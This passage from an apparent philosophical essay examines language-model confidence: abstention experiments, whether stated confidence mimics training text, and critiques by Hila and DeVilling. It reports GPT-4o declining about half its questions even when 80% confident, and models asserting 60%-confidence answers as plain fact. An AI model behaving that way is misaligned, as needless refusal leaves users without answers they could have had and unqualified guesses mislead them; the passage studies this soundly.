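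In another experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage sure, and varied the percentage. This resembles the test of skill proposed earlier, in which we change the penalty for errors. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its remaining answers were more accurate. But it was far too cautious. When told to answer if it was more than 46% sure, it declined about half the time even when its calibrated confidence was 80%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

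Abstention in these models thus depends on confidence, as full aptness requires, but it does not pick out the right answers very well. When Gemma declined two-thirds of the questions, it got 59.2% of the rest right, compared with 53.7% when it answered nearly everything. GPT-4o's confidence separated right from wrong answers much better, with a reported AUROC of 0.90. If it had declined strictly in order of confidence, its accuracy should have risen by more than five points. The first abstention prompt may be part of the reason, since it warned that some questions might have no correct option. Some refusals may have been judgements about the question, not about the model's own ability.

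### Copying how confident people sound

A model may sound sure about a subject only because people who write about it sound sure. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier study that interpreted models' confidence scores as based on mimicking the language of their training text.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace stated confidence to its sources. They used OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They estimated which documents had more influence on the stated confidence by comparing how training on each document and training on the reply would change the model.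 They report a ratio, which is above 1 when the documents about the subject more often had the greater influence.

Only the largest model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, leaned towards generic talk about confidence, with a ratio of 0.78. The ratio was 1.42 for the version with 7 billion weights and 1.16 for the older OLMo with 7 billion. Xia and colleagues suggest that the largest model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They also acknowledge that matching documents by shared words misses relevant texts, and that their method is a first step. A less worrying explanation is that a model could learn what expressions of confidence mean from generic talk and still apply them well to particular subjects. People also learn what "70% sure" means from conversations unrelated to opera, and can still use the phrase well when they talk about opera.

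The experiments on Gemma count against the simplest version of the copying theory, which says that confidence depends on the topic. Kumaran and colleagues gave the model wrong answers that it had not produced, and it rejected the less plausible ones more reliably. The topic stayed the same while the answer changed, so the topic can't explain the difference. In the abstention study, the content of the questions predicted refusals poorly.

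A subtler version is harder to rule out: the model may have learned how firmly people assert particular claims, including the claim that Smyth composed *The Wreckers*. Its confidence would still be informative, because people's firmness about a claim is some evidence that it is true. A careful reader who finds that every biographer hedges about a date will hedge too. Copying goes wrong when the writers know something that the model does not. A biography of an obscure athlete may be full of confident statements, and a model that has retained none of them should be unsure. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found seem to track whether the model has retained such facts, which copying people's tone would not produce.

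### Two critics

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, grants models something close to reliabilist justification but denies them the reflective kind. In Hila's view, models reliably transmit information whose reflective basis people have already established. Someone with reflective knowledge understands why a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently evaluates the reliability of its sources, and has a duty to do so in their areas of competence. Hila mainly worries that people may stop trying to understand things if a reliable machine gives them the results.

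The experiments do not show that models meet the first part of this standard, since a model can have a signal that "Ethel Smyth" fits the question without understanding why historians credit her with the opera. Whether models meet the second part is less clear. A model that declines a question because it is unsure is evaluating its own reliability as a source, though Gemma does this poorly. It cannot be transmitting someone else's evaluation, since nobody established in advance which questions Gemma would get wrong. Hila's conclusion therefore holds better for the content of a model's answers than for its confidence in them. Experiments of this kind could not show that a model has a duty, and a reliabilist like Sosa would not require one for animal knowledge. But Hila holds that only reflective justification produces knowledge, so Hila and Sosa would disagree no matter how well models judged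 themselves.

*The Polite Liar* objects to how models state their answers. DeVilling compares the calibrated model that states its 60% answer about the steam engine as fact to a doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis and tells the patient "You definitely have it". The doctor is irresponsible, even if such diagnoses are right 60% of the time. The paper proposes that a model's wording should follow its confidence, with plain statements above 90%, qualified ones between 60% and 80%, and admissions of uncertainty below that. More generally, the force of an assertion should be proportional to the evidence for it, though DeVilling concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure that evidence.

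Sosa's distinction between guessing and judging helps explain why it is wrong to state a claim without qualification when one is only 60% confident in it. Doing so presents a guess as a judgement. This does no harm in the eye test, because the technician knows that the patient has to guess at the smallest letters. Someone who asks a chatbot about the steam engine doesn't know that the answer is a guess.

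DeVilling also claims that the wording of a reply operates independently of the model's token probabilities. This has some support in Gemma, where token probability explains only a small share of stated confidence. But a model's words can still depend on something else inside it. Gemma's confidence ratings depend on an internal evaluation, and they separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as token probability did (0.74 against 0.76). They were also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 against 0.20. So when someone asks a model for a rating, its words can be a more accurate guide than its token probabilities.

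All of these experiments prompted the model for a rating, a verdict or a choice to decline. DeVilling's complaint is about ordinary replies, in which nobody asks for an assessment and the model answers without qualification. Gemma evaluates an answer before anyone asks it to, so the doubt may already exist when the user reads the unqualified sentence. This makes the complaint more serious in one way, but it also makes the fault look easier to repair, since developers would need to teach the model to express an assessment it already makes.
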